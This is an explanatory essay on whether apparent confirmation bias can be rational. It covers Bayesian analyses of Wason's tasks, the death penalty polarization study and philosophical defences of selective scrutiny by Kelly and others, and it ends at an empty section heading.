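# When apparent confirmation bias is rational: Bayesian and philosophical arguments

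## Confirmation bias, Bayes' rule and the choice of tests

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have used the name for at least three habits. People choose tests that they expect to support their hypothesis. They look harder for flaws in unwelcome findings. They also update their beliefs in a lopsided way, so that two people with opposed views can read the same mixed evidence and both become more confident, a result psychologists call belief polarization.

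For a long time most psychologists took these habits as clear evidence of irrationality. Since the 1980s some Bayesian psychologists and epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief) have argued that each habit can follow from sound inference, given what the person already believed. The dispute is partly about how people reason and partly about how they ought to reason. Judging how they ought to reason requires a standard, which most defenders of these habits take from Bayes' rule.

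### Bayes' rule

A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before seeing some evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how probable it is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. With probabilities written as odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

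posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a car's fuel pump is faulty, or odds of 1 to 4. A warning light comes on in 60% of cars with a faulty pump and in 20% of cars with a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 3. If the light comes on, the mechanic's odds should rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A colleague who started at 80% (4 to 1) should end at 12 to 1, or about 92%. They still disagree even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence.

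According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Bayesian models of cognition explain aspects of human behaviour as the result of rational probabilistic inference. "Rational" here means rational given a person's priors. Bayes' rule determines how much the mechanic should revise the initial estimate of 20%, but not whether that estimate was sensible. So a Bayesian defence of an apparent bias has to specify the background beliefs that would make the behaviour correct. Whether real people hold those beliefs, and whether they have good grounds for them, are separate questions.

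Bayes' rule also applies only after the evidence has been collected. Choosing which evidence to collect requires additional theory, and experimental research on confirmation bias began by studying that choice.

### Wason's two tasks

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. The students had to find the rule by writing down their own triples, with a reason for each, and after each one they learned whether it fitted. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude".

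Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first try. Thirteen made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one never announced anything. The most common first error was "increasing in intervals of two". Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer triples (3.7 on average, against 8 for those who got it right), and most of those triples fitted the idea they already had. One 19-year-old tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103, and announced that the numbers go up by two. When told this was wrong, she switched to a new rule, that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. Three triples later she announced the same rule in different words, saying that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. She gave up after 45 minutes.

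Wason's second task, from 1966, uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. Participants must pick the cards that need turning over to find out whether this rule is true: if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, the psychologists Oaksford and Chater (1994) cite figures from earlier work in which 4% of people chose that pair, 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose only A.

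The usual reading of both results draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that no number of favourable instances can prove a general law, while a single counterexample refutes it. On this view, scientists should look for counterexamples. The student with the triples did not look for one before her first announcement. Turning over the 2 cannot produce one either, since a consonant on the back would not break the rule. Wason considered a more charitable explanation, that practice with number-series puzzles had led students to assume only one rule could fit. He thought this might excuse the thirteen who went wrong once, but it could hardly excuse the nine who went on as before after hearing that their first rule was wrong.

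### How a positive test can falsify

The first major reply came from Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They call a test positive when it examines a case that should have a given property if one's hypothesis is right, and negative when it examines a case that should lack it. People prefer positive tests. But "seeking disconfirmation" can mean either running negative tests or running the tests most likely to prove one wrong, and Popper's advice concerns only the second. Whether negative tests are likely to prove a hypothesis wrong depends on how the cases it picks out overlap with the cases that actually have the property.

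Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, a hypothesis picks out 100, the true rule picks out 100, and 50 are in both sets. A positive test draws from the 100 items that fit the hypothesis. Half of those don't fit the true rule, so the test has a 50% chance of exposing the error. A negative test draws from the other 900 items. Only 50 of those fit the true rule, so the chance is about 6%. In this example, a person who tests an item that fits their hypothesis is nine times as likely to discover that it is wrong as one who tests an item that doesn't.

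Klayman and Ha give the general relation. Write *t* for the share of all items that have the property, *h* for the share that the hypothesis picks out, and *F⁺* and *F⁻* for the chances that a positive and a negative test expose an error. Then

*F⁺* = (1 − *t*/*h*) + *F⁻* × (1 − *h*)/*h*

If the hypothesis is about the right size, *h* equals *t* and the first term vanishes, leaving *F⁻* multiplied by (1 − *t*)/*t*. This multiplier is greater than 1 whenever the property belongs to fewer than half the items. If *t* is one in ten, it is nine, as in the worked case. When a disease is rare, a missed case is hard to find among people whom nobody thought at risk. Healthy people inside the supposed risk group are much easier to find, and finding one can refute the hypothesis just as well.

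The defence assumes that the property is uncommon and that the hypothesis covers roughly as many cases as the truth does. Klayman and Ha think both assumptions usually hold. If 80% of a population had some disease, investigators would probably try to explain immunity instead. And few people have much confidence in a hypothesis that they believe predicts far too many or too few cases.

The 2-4-6 task breaks the second condition. Every triple that fits the hypothesis "goes up by two" also fits the true rule, "any increasing numbers", so *F⁺* is zero and no positive test can fail. The true rule is not common, since only about a sixth of all triples are in increasing order, but the hypothesis is far too narrow. A negative test picked at random would expose the error about one time in six.

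Positive tests would have worked for the same student under other rules. If the rule had been "three even numbers", her first triple, 1 3 5, would have refuted her hypothesis. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have refuted it, because any triple that does not go up by two is also not a run of consecutive even numbers. A student given 2, 4, 6 cannot know which of these situations she is in. The experiment therefore shows that positive testing can fail completely, but gives little evidence of how often it fails elsewhere.

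This justifies the students' choice of tests better than it justifies their confidence. Each triple that went up by two was certain to fit whether the rule was "goes up by two" or "any increasing numbers", so the likelihood ratio between those two rules was 1 every time. Three such results gave no reason to prefer the narrow rule to the broad one, let alone to have the high confidence that the instructions had asked for.

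### Expected information gain and the four cards

Besides possibly refuting a hypothesis, a test can be worth running because a favourable result would make the hypothesis much more probable. Bayesians put both kinds of result on one scale by measuring uncertainty in bits. Uncertainty is the sum, over all the hypotheses, of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. A test can then be valued by its expected information gain, which is the starting uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the test. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probabilities for each possible result, from which the remaining uncertainty is calculated, and the average weights each result by how likely it is.

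Oaksford and Chater applied this to the card task. In their model, the participant is deciding whether every vowel has an even number on its back or letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose these two hypotheses start out equally likely, one card in ten has a vowel, and one in ten of the cards without a vowel has an even number.

If the rule holds, the back of the 7 never shows a vowel. If letters and numbers are unrelated, it shows one 10% of the time. When the rule starts at a probability of 50%, turning the 7 therefore has a 5% chance of revealing a vowel, which would refute the rule, and a 95% chance of revealing a consonant, which would raise the rule's probability only to about 53%. The expected information gain is 0.05 bits. The back of the 2 shows a vowel 53% of the time if the rule holds and 10% of the time if letters and numbers are unrelated. Neither result can refute the rule,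 but a vowel would favour it with a likelihood ratio above 5. The expected gain is 0.16 bits, three times that of the 7, which is the correct choice by deductive logic.

The table compares the model's values with the choices that Oaksford and Chater pooled from 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants. The last column gives the model's values when half the cards have vowels and half of the rest have even numbers.

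| Card | Share of people who turned it | Gain in bits, properties rare | Gain in bits, properties common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | 16% | 0 | 0 |

The order of the gains matches the order of people's choices when the properties are rare. If they are common, the 7 becomes as valuable as the A, and the 2 is nearly worthless. This match therefore depends on what Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption, that people treat the properties named in a rule as uncommon.

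The paper's argument is that people carry the assumption over from ordinary life, where it suits the claims they meet. It would be an odd belief about these particular cards, since half of all whole numbers are even. One of the paper's examples is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. Most people have not eaten tripe lately and most are not sick, so asking a sick person what they ate is a better use of time than asking a healthy one. On this account, the card choices are a sensible habit misapplied to a strange task, which is a weaker defence than showing that they are right for the task itself.

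Other psychologists soon criticized the model. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that it was wrong as a standard of good reasoning and could not fit some of the experimental data. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic after all. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). They offered an equivalent measure to answer Evans and Over's first objection and a modified model to answer the second, and they maintained their position against Laming.

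### Two further defences

Klayman and Ha's argument concerns a person testing one hypothesis, whereas someone in the 2-4-6 task wants to find the true rule among a great many candidates. Navarro and Perfors (2011) analyse that search in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*. The best question is one for which the answer would be yes under half of the remaining candidates, because either answer then eliminates half of them. An ideal reasoner who could consider every candidate would look for such a question and would have no preference for positive tests.

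People can keep only a few candidate rules in mind. If rules are sparse, meaning that on average they cover less than half of the domain, most candidates imply a no to most questions. Asking about an item that fits the few rules one has in mind brings the number that imply a yes closer to half. If 32 rules are still possible and each covers a quarter of the items, an average of 8 rules imply a yes to a random question. That average rises to 8.75 for a question that fits the one rule in mind, and to 11 for a question that fits four rules in mind. The target is 16, so asking about items that fit does help, but only slightly for someone with a single rule in mind.

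Navarro and Perfors derive a preference for sparse rules from the principle that members of a good category resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Logic alone gives no such preference, because for every small category there is a large one containing everything else. Large categories average similarity over many pairs, which brings their scores closer to the middle, so very good and very bad categories tend to be small. Navarro and Perfors checked this on people's similarity ratings for 15 kinship terms, which allow 32,768 possible groupings. For example, mother, father, daughter and son make an excellent category, while the other eleven terms together make a mediocre one.

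Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking Confirmation Is Rational for Deterministic Hypotheses*, prove that testing the outcome one's current theory predicts is optimal when every hypothesis is deterministic and makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. The result requires no assumption about rarity and holds whether the aim is to maximise expected information gain or the chance of falsifying the current hypothesis.

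Suppose the favoured hypothesis, with a probability of 40%, predicts that a red light comes next, while rivals at 35% and 25% predict green and blue. Asking "will it be red?" refutes the favoured hypothesis 60% of the time, compared with 35% for "will it be green?" The question about red also yields more information because it splits the probability more evenly, 40 to 60 against 35 to 65. However, the theorem requires each hypothesis to predict exactly one outcome, which is a demanding condition. Rules about triples do not meet it, because "goes up by two" allows infinitely many triples.

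### Do people respond to rarity?

If people use positive tests because such tests are informative, they should use them less when the tests are less informative, whereas people who use them out of fixed habit should keep using them anyway.

Some of the evidence comes from card tasks with a negated rule, such as "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other". Nearly every number is "not 2", so the second property is now common, and under the model the card that could falsify the rule is more valuable to turn. In the experiments that Oaksford and Chater pooled, an average of 14.8 participants chose the falsifying number card under rules of this form, against 6.3 under the plain rule. But this result also fits Evans's long-standing argument that people simply pick the cards a rule names, because the falsifying card here is the 2.

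Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014), in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*, varied rarity directly. Participants sorted 64 drawings of imaginary plankton into those rich and those poor in a valuable substance, knowing that 25%, 50% or 75% were rich. Before submitting their answer, they could ask the program to label a random example of either kind. Examples of the less common kind are more informative. The 180 people in the analysis shifted their requests towards the less common kind, even when it was the plankton poor in the substance, but the most popular strategy throughout was to ask for equal numbers of both.

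Two findings complicate the favourable interpretation. Across all conditions, 52% of requests were for the rich plankton, slightly more than half, and information value does not explain the excess. The shift was also statistically significant only in the trials where people sorted almost perfectly. In the other 245, it went in the same direction but could have been due to chance. People may be sensitive to rarity mainly when they have understood the problem well.

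Critics have pointed to card-task experiments that they consider inconsistent with the model. Oaksford and Chater, who created the model and had revised it by then, reviewed those experiments and the theoretical objections in *Optimal data selection* (2003). They concluded that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task. The plankton experiment gives clearer evidence that people can adapt their tests to rarity than the negated card rules do, because it varied rarity without adding a negation to any rule.

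### When positive testing is a mistake

The constant risk is that a hypothesis is too narrow, and some institutions are set up so that they never find out. Klayman and Ha discuss the example of a university admissions panel, following an earlier analysis by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth. The panel can see how the students it admitted turn out, which is a positive test of its criteria, but it cannot see how the rejected applicants would have done. It will notice its bad admissions and tighten the criteria in response, but it won't be able to tell when they have become too strict. This may be tolerable if the panel minds bad admissions much more than missed talent. A clinic screening for a dangerous infectious disease has the opposite priorities, so it should check people who tested negative.

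Positive testing also fails when the answer to a question would be much the same under either hypothesis. In studies by Mark Snyder and William Swann, people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert tended to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts can answer this much as extroverts do, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Klayman and Ha blame the uninformative question rather than positive testing itself. Asking a suspected introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, and a good one. Later studies found that people choose more informative questions like this when they are available.

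Choosing the 2 instead of the 7 in the card task is a different kind of mistake, at least if the aim is to check an "if… then" rule for exceptions. The rule allows even numbers behind consonants, so the 2 cannot reveal an exception, whereas a vowel behind the 7 would be one. People see this easily when the setting makes the exception vivid. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox recast the rule as "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19", and far more participants checked the beer drinkers and the underage people than chose the equivalent cards in the original task.

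A similar change helps people with the 2-4-6 task. In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues kept the rule but labelled increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED", instead of describing them as fitting or not fitting the rule. Participants had to work out what defined each category. Klayman and Ha report that success improved greatly, although these participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual. The participants treated DAX and MED as two hypotheses and tested each one positively, and a positive test of a guess about MED is also a negative test of the matching guess about DAX.

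## The death penalty study and Kelly's defence of selective scrutiny

Participants in Wason's tasks chose which evidence to look at. On most public questions, other people have already collected the evidence, and a reader mainly decides how closely to examine it. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two conflicting studies and recorded how each side judged them.

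### Two invented studies

The three psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm, consistent views, 24 in favour of capital punishment and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The psychologists varied which method produced which finding, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

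For each study, the students first read a card giving only the finding, then a full account that included critics' objections and the researchers' replies. They rated the study's quality and how much it had changed their views, using scales from −8 to 8. In the table, positive numbers mean a good rating or a shift towards supporting the death penalty.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
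| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported shift, finding of deterrence alone | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Reported shift, finding of no deterrence alone | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Reported shift, full account of deterrence study | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Reported shift, full account of no-deterrence study | 0.7 | −0.8 |

Each side gave a higher rating to the study that agreed with it. When the students had read only the findings, both sides moved in the same direction. After reading the full accounts, however, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed, whichever study they had read.

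Lord and colleagues did not think the ratings themselves were a mistake. People with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect that a study contradicting it is flawed. In the researchers' view, the students went wrong when they then used the studies to strengthen the belief that had shaped their ratings.

Bayes' rule supports this distinction in a simple case. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. The supporter thinks any study has a 50% chance of being sound, in which case it finds the truth, and a 50% chance of being worthless, in which case its finding is a coin toss. After reading one study on each side, the supporter should give the favourable study a 53% chance of being sound and the unfavourable one only 13%. But confidence in deterrence should stay at 80%, because the two likelihood ratios, 3 and 1/3, cancel out. The unfavourable study's low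 rating is a consequence of the 80%, so using that rating to push the 80% higher would count the same belief twice. (A later Bayesian reanalysis of the experiment argued that richer background beliefs can change this answer.)

### Repeating the experiment

The students reported their own changes of opinion, and people may be poor judges of such changes. A student annoyed by a weak study might report a shift that never happened. Later researchers therefore also measured opinions before and after the reading.

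Later studies have also found uneven ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* and found a substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. The bias was associated with the attitude changes people reported. Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. People rated arguments as stronger when they agreed with them, and argued against those they disagreed with.

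Belief polarization has held up much less well. By the late 2010s, no replication that compared opinions before and after had found the two groups moving apart. Some individuals do polarize, which Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, called a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence. They counted a move from a moderate view to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but not a move from neutral to moderate. They also suggested that thinking about the topic might be enough to produce the changes, whatever the evidence.

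A 2014 online replication closely matched the original results when it used the same methods. Among the 118 people who read the mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 2.6 points further in favour and opponents 3.1 points further against. But the political scientists who ran the replication also randomly assigned other people to read different combinations of studies, which the 1979 study had not done. People on both sides shifted their beliefs about deterrence in the direction of the evidence they read, whether the change was self-reported or measured by comparing scores from before and after.

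Selective scrutiny is therefore much better established than the polarization it supposedly causes. The philosopher Thomas Kelly considered both well confirmed when he wrote the best-known defence of people who behave like the students. His argument about what people are entitled to believe does not depend on how often they polarize, but it matters less in practice if few do.

### The dogmatism paradox

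Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) starts with a way of resisting evidence that nobody defends, taken from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose I believe, with good reason, that the death penalty deters murder. It follows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. Since I want to believe the truth, I should ignore misleading evidence, and so I should ignore all evidence against deterrence. A friend of the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce reasoned much like this, begging Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies made Peirce give up his belief in free trade.

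Each step looks sound, yet the conclusion is absurd. Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's 1973 solution, which is that acquiring contrary evidence can remove the justification for dismissing it. Before seeing any notice, someone who remembers that the library closes at eight can justifiably think that a notice giving another time would be wrong. But when they see a notice on the door giving six as the closing time, they may no longer be justified in believing that the library closes at eight. If so, they have also lost their grounds for calling the notice misleading.

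The students in the death penalty experiment examined the study that challenged their view more closely than the one that supported it, whereas Peirce's friend ignored unwelcome evidence. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich judged the students' criticisms of the unwelcome study to be largely appropriate. Similarly, other experiments show that people are better at spotting a fallacy when they reject the argument's conclusion.

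### What closer scrutiny can find

To show why this difference matters, Kelly imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*. In both, Cebes is sure that humans have no immortal soul, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. The first Cebes reasons that because the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a mistake, and he stops there. The second also suspects a mistake, so he studies the argument with unusual care and finds that one of its terms changes meaning halfway through, which he would have missed with a more open mind.

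Both keep their belief because they already held it. But when asked what is wrong with the argument, the first Cebes can only repeat that its conclusion is false, while the second can point to the ambiguous term. That ambiguity would be just as good a reason to reject the argument if a believer in immortal souls had pointed it out. The second Cebes's earlier opinion explains how he found the flaw, but it is not part of his case against the argument. Kelly allows that in a few cases it is reasonable to reject an argument as the first Cebes does. For example, the ancient Greeks who heard Zeno's proofs that nothing can move were right to reject them, even if they could not say where the proofs went wrong.

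People also look harder for other explanations when a finding is unwelcome. Suppose state A has the death penalty, neighbouring state B does not, and A has a lower murder rate. A supporter of the death penalty is likely to accept deterrence as the explanation. An opponent will look for other possible causes, and may find a good one. Kelly argues that the opponent should then treat the figures as weaker evidence for deterrence than the supporter does, because how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows of. His historical example is the idea that living things suit their surroundings because God designed them that way. Darwin's theory weakened the case for design by offering another explanation, and would have done so even if there had been no reason to prefer it.

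A reader who thinks A and B are otherwise alike might give A an 80% chance of having the lower murder rate if the death penalty deters murder, and a 50% chance if it makes no difference. The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, so finding a lower rate in A would raise a 50% prior for deterrence to 62%. Another reader realises that the states may also differ in age, wealth and policing, and that these differences could easily hide the effect of the death penalty. For this reader, the 80% might drop to 60%. The ratio would then be 1.2, and the same finding would raise the prior only to 55%.

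Such differences add up over many studies. People come to know of many more alternative explanations for unwelcome findings than for welcome ones, so each side's original belief gains an advantage even if everyone weighs what they know correctly.

Kelly's argument cannot justify some of the students' answers. Finding a flaw in a study, or another explanation for its result, can reduce its force to nothing, but does not normally turn it into evidence for the opposite conclusion. Yet supporters of the death penalty said that the full account of the study that found no deterrence had made them more supportive. Either they misreported the change or they made a mistake that Kelly's argument does not cover.

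### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Kelly's main objection to dogmatism is that it makes belief depend on the order in which evidence happens to arrive. Suppose two equally reliable experts disagree. A dogmatist will believe whichever expert they ask first and dismiss the other, even if the only reason for asking that expert first was that her office was closer. Many philosophers hold that the order in which a person gets evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe.

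Kelly uses the same principle against Lord and colleagues, who allowed people with well-supported beliefs to give contrary studies less weight. Even a modest discount can make a reader's final belief depend on the order of the studies. In the earlier example, where studies are either sound or worthless, a reader might start out 50% confident in deterrence and, before counting each finding, adjust the study's chance of being sound to fit their current opinion. This reader ends up 60% confident if the study supporting deterrence comes first and 40% confident if it comes second, whereas Bayes' rule gives 50% in either order.

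Selective scrutiny seems to have the same fault. Someone who reads a favourable study first will form a belief, examine the next study more critically because of it, and end up more confident than someone who read the same two studies in the reverse order.

Kelly replies that these two readers do not end up with the same evidence. They have the same data, such as the murder rates, but evidence in the broad sense includes everything a person is aware of that affects what they are justified in believing, including the flaws they have noticed and the rival explanations they have thought of. The two readers differ in these, so they may reasonably reach different conclusions. If they had noticed the same flaws and thought of the same explanations, they ought to agree, whatever order they had read the studies in. The order matters only because it influenced what each of them discovered.

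This reply only works for readers who have found a particular fault in the study. A supporter who reads an unwelcome study closely, finds no such fault, and discounts it anyway is in the same position as the first Cebes.

### Reasonable habits and reasonable beliefs

Kelly considers how much time to spend checking a study a practical question. Someone with a plane to catch may have good reason to stop thinking about an argument, but catching the plane has no bearing on how likely the conclusion is to be true. He therefore treats the habit of uneven scrutiny separately from the beliefs it produces.

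Kelly defends selective scrutiny by comparing it to scientific practice. Scientists work much harder to explain results that conflict with their accepted theory than to find new explanations for results that fit it, and few people think they should divide their effort equally. Kelly admits that the comparison does not settle the matter, because an established scientific theory may have earned more trust than one person's opinions.

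Kelly thinks people's beliefs are reasonable when their confidence matches their total evidence, even if something has skewed that evidence without their knowledge. Suppose everything I know about a man called Leopold comes from you, and you tell me only the bad things. If I have no reason to distrust you, it is reasonable for me to think badly of him. Once I find out that you left out the good things, I have to reconsider.

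People who learn how selective scrutiny works also know that their evidence probably favours whatever they believed at the start. Kelly says they should become less confident of those beliefs, though Kevin Dorst later disputed this. Kelly's defence therefore covers only people who are blamelessly unaware of the habit. He is less sure about them than about the Leopold case, because their own thinking distorts their evidence, whereas in the Leopold case someone else distorts it. The warning against overconfidence applies especially to opinions people picked up in childhood. They may have much better arguments for these opinions now, but holding the opinions for years has influenced which arguments they found.

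### McWilliams's objection and Westfall's reply

In *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, the philosopher Emily McWilliams (2021) argues that even people unaware of their selective scrutiny are not justified in becoming more confident. She accepts Kelly's description of how people treat evidence and argues, as he does, from evidentialism, the view that what a person is justified in believing depends on the evidence they have. But she objects that he counts too little as evidence. A supporter of the death penalty who skims a welcome study may miss a flaw that a little more thought about the same pages would have revealed, only because they had no motive to look for it. McWilliams calls such a flaw a motivated defeater and counts it as part of the supporter's evidence whether or not they notice it, so on her view the extra confidence is unjustified. Otherwise, she warns, people could justifiably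 become very confident by repeatedly skimming bad studies.

The objection is especially strong for the original experiment, because the full account of each study included critics' objections. The students therefore could not claim to be unaware of what might be wrong with the study they liked. Opponents of the death penalty may still have thought of further objections to the study that found deterrence, as Kelly's defence requires.

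In the chapter *Affective polarization, evidence, and evidentialism*, also from 2021, McWilliams argues instead that evidentialism does not imply that beliefs people protect through biased searching and reading are unjustified. Because such beliefs still seem unjustified, McWilliams takes this as a reason to doubt that evidentialism is a complete account of justification.

In *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, Mason Westfall (2024) defends Kelly's conclusion by different means. He replies that, without some limit, motivated defeaters would include every flaw that endless study could uncover, and nobody who had overlooked a subtle mistake would ever be justified. A perfect reasoner would miss nothing, but people with limited time need a standard they can meet. Westfall accepts that bad evidence justifies nothing below some minimum level of scrutiny, though he does not know where to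 set that minimum. Above it, he thinks people should look harder where they have most reason to expect a mistake. If a friend you know to be kind appears to do something cruel, it makes sense to ask whether you have misunderstood, but doing the same after every kind act would be a neurotic waste of time.

This defence has two drawbacks. It works fully only if the original belief was justified, and many political opinions would not meet that condition. It also requires giving up the principle that the order in which evidence arrives doesn't matter, at least for imperfect reasoners. Westfall rejects Kelly's way of saving that principle because it implies that people change their evidence whenever they think about it.

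Westfall also rejects Kelly's limit. If merely recognising the habit in oneself were a reason to lose confidence, people who noticed that they read opposing arguments about vaccines or climate change mainly to find the errors would have to become less sure of their own views. He thinks that would be absurd when the other side's evidence is poor. Discovering that intelligent people disagree may be a reason for doubt, but he sees this as a general problem about disagreement that polarization does not add to.

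This underestimates what people learn when they find out how they have been searching. Suppose someone has read ten studies on each side of a question. She checked the unwelcome ones carefully and found serious flaws in six, but only skimmed the welcome ones and found flaws in two. That leaves eight apparently sound studies for her view and four against. If she has no independent reason to think one side's studies are worse, she should expect about four more of the studies she skimmed to be flawed, which would leave the two sides level. Strong independent evidence for her view, like the evidence that vaccines are safe, would give her reason to expect fewer flaws on her own side and to make a smaller correction.

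## How the same evidence can rationally drive two people apart

Kelly defended people who move apart because they notice different things in what they read. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), the psychologists Jern, Chang and Kemp argue that two people can rationally move apart even if they notice the same things and agree about how the evidence came about. They first made the argument in 2009, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*.

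One of their examples is an unfinished chess game that Smith and Jones have left in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones has them, so he becomes more confident that Jones is. Both reasoned well from their beliefs about who was playing White.

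### When two people must move in the same direction

Suppose instead that two people agree on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. They then have the same likelihood ratio, so both become more confident in the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and less confident if it is below 1. Their priors affect how confident they end up, but not whether their confidence rises or falls.

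Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks to find out when this applies. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable also has a table giving its probability for every combination of the variables that influence it. They assume that two people agree on all the arrows and tables, except that their priors may differ for variables with no arrows pointing to them.

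They prove that if every path from those variables to the evidence runs through the hypothesis, the evidence must move both people's beliefs in the same direction. Given whether the hypothesis is true, their other disagreements don't affect what evidence they should expect, so their likelihood ratios match. If some path bypasses the hypothesis, the ratios can differ. In the chess game, who has the white pieces affects whether White is winning, regardless of which player is better, so two people who disagree about who has white can draw opposite conclusions about who is better.

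By the same proof, a network that rules out polarization also rules out compromise in which opponents move towards each other, because in both cases one person gains confidence while the other loses it. This undermines the view, held by many psychologists, that opponents who read mixed evidence may reasonably move towards each other but never apart.

### Alice, Bob and the death penalty

Jern and colleagues apply this to the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study on each side. They suppose that researchers tend to find what they expect. If most experts are right about deterrence, the truth and the researchers' expectations favour the same result, and a study has a 90% chance of finding it. If most experts are wrong, the truth and the expectations favour opposite results, and a study is equally likely to find either one.

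Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters murder, but only 20% confident that most experts believe it does. Bob is 20% confident that it deters murder and 80% confident that most experts believe it does. The table shows the probability each of them assigns to the four possible situations. The "mixed results" column gives the chance that one study finds deterrence and the other does not, in a given order.

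| Does it deter? | Do experts think so? | Chance a study finds deterrence | Chance of mixed results | Alice's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 9% | 16% | 16% |
| Yes | No | 50% | 25% | 64% | 4% |
| No | Yes | 50% | 25% | 4% | 64% |
| No | No | 10% | 9% | 16% | 16% |

To update on the two studies, Alice multiplies each of her priors by the chance of mixed results. The two rows with deterrence add up to 17.4% and the two without it to 2.4%, so her confidence in deterrence should rise to about 88%. Bob's figures are reversed, so his confidence should fall to about 12%.

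Alice and Bob agree that mixed results are more likely if the experts are wrong (25%) than if they are right (9%). After seeing mixed results, both become more confident that the experts are wrong, going from 68% to 86%. But Alice thinks the experts deny that the death penalty deters crime, while Bob thinks they accept it. So Alice becomes more confident that the death penalty deters crime, and Bob becomes less confident.

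The order in which they read the studies doesn't affect their final beliefs. The opposing study alone should lower Alice from 80% to about 67%, and the supporting study should then raise her to 88%. In the reverse order, she would go up to 93% and then down to 88%. Her shift after the first study fits the finding that supporters and opponents moved in the same direction after reading a single result.

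It does not fit the supporters who said the full account of the study against deterrence had made them more supportive. With these probabilities, an opposing study can never raise anyone's confidence in deterrence, because its chance of appearing is at most 50% if deterrence is real and at least 50% if it is not. Jern and colleagues acknowledge such a mismatch in one of the two orders. They add that it is hard to tell whether the mismatch was due to chance, because Lord and colleagues did not report how much individual answers varied.

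### Does Alice count her prior twice?

Lord and colleagues thought their participants were wrong to judge evidence by a belief and then use that evidence to strengthen the same belief. They called this biased assimilation. It does count the prior twice in the earlier example, where any study is either sound or worthless, but Jern and colleagues reply that it can be rational in other cases.

If deterrence is real, Alice should give mixed results a 21.8% chance (20% of 9%, plus 80% of 25%). If it is not, she should give them a 12.2% chance. Her likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.8, and the only opinion of hers it depends on is her 20% credence in an expert consensus. Her 80% credence in deterrence enters the calculation once, as prior odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives about 7 to 1, or 88%.

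Alice's belief strengthens because of her opinion of the experts, which she could have held without supporting the death penalty. Changing her priors confirms this. Someone who was undecided about deterrence but shared Alice's opinion of the experts should rise from 50% to 64% confidence in it. A supporter who started at 80% and thought there was an 80% chance that most experts agreed with her should fall to 69%.

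A reader who discounts an unwelcome study only because it is unwelcome, and then becomes more confident, is still counting the prior twice. Jern and colleagues also warn against discarding the unwelcome study instead of treating it as probably misleading. If Alice discarded it, she would end up at 93% instead of 88%.

### Do people reason like this?

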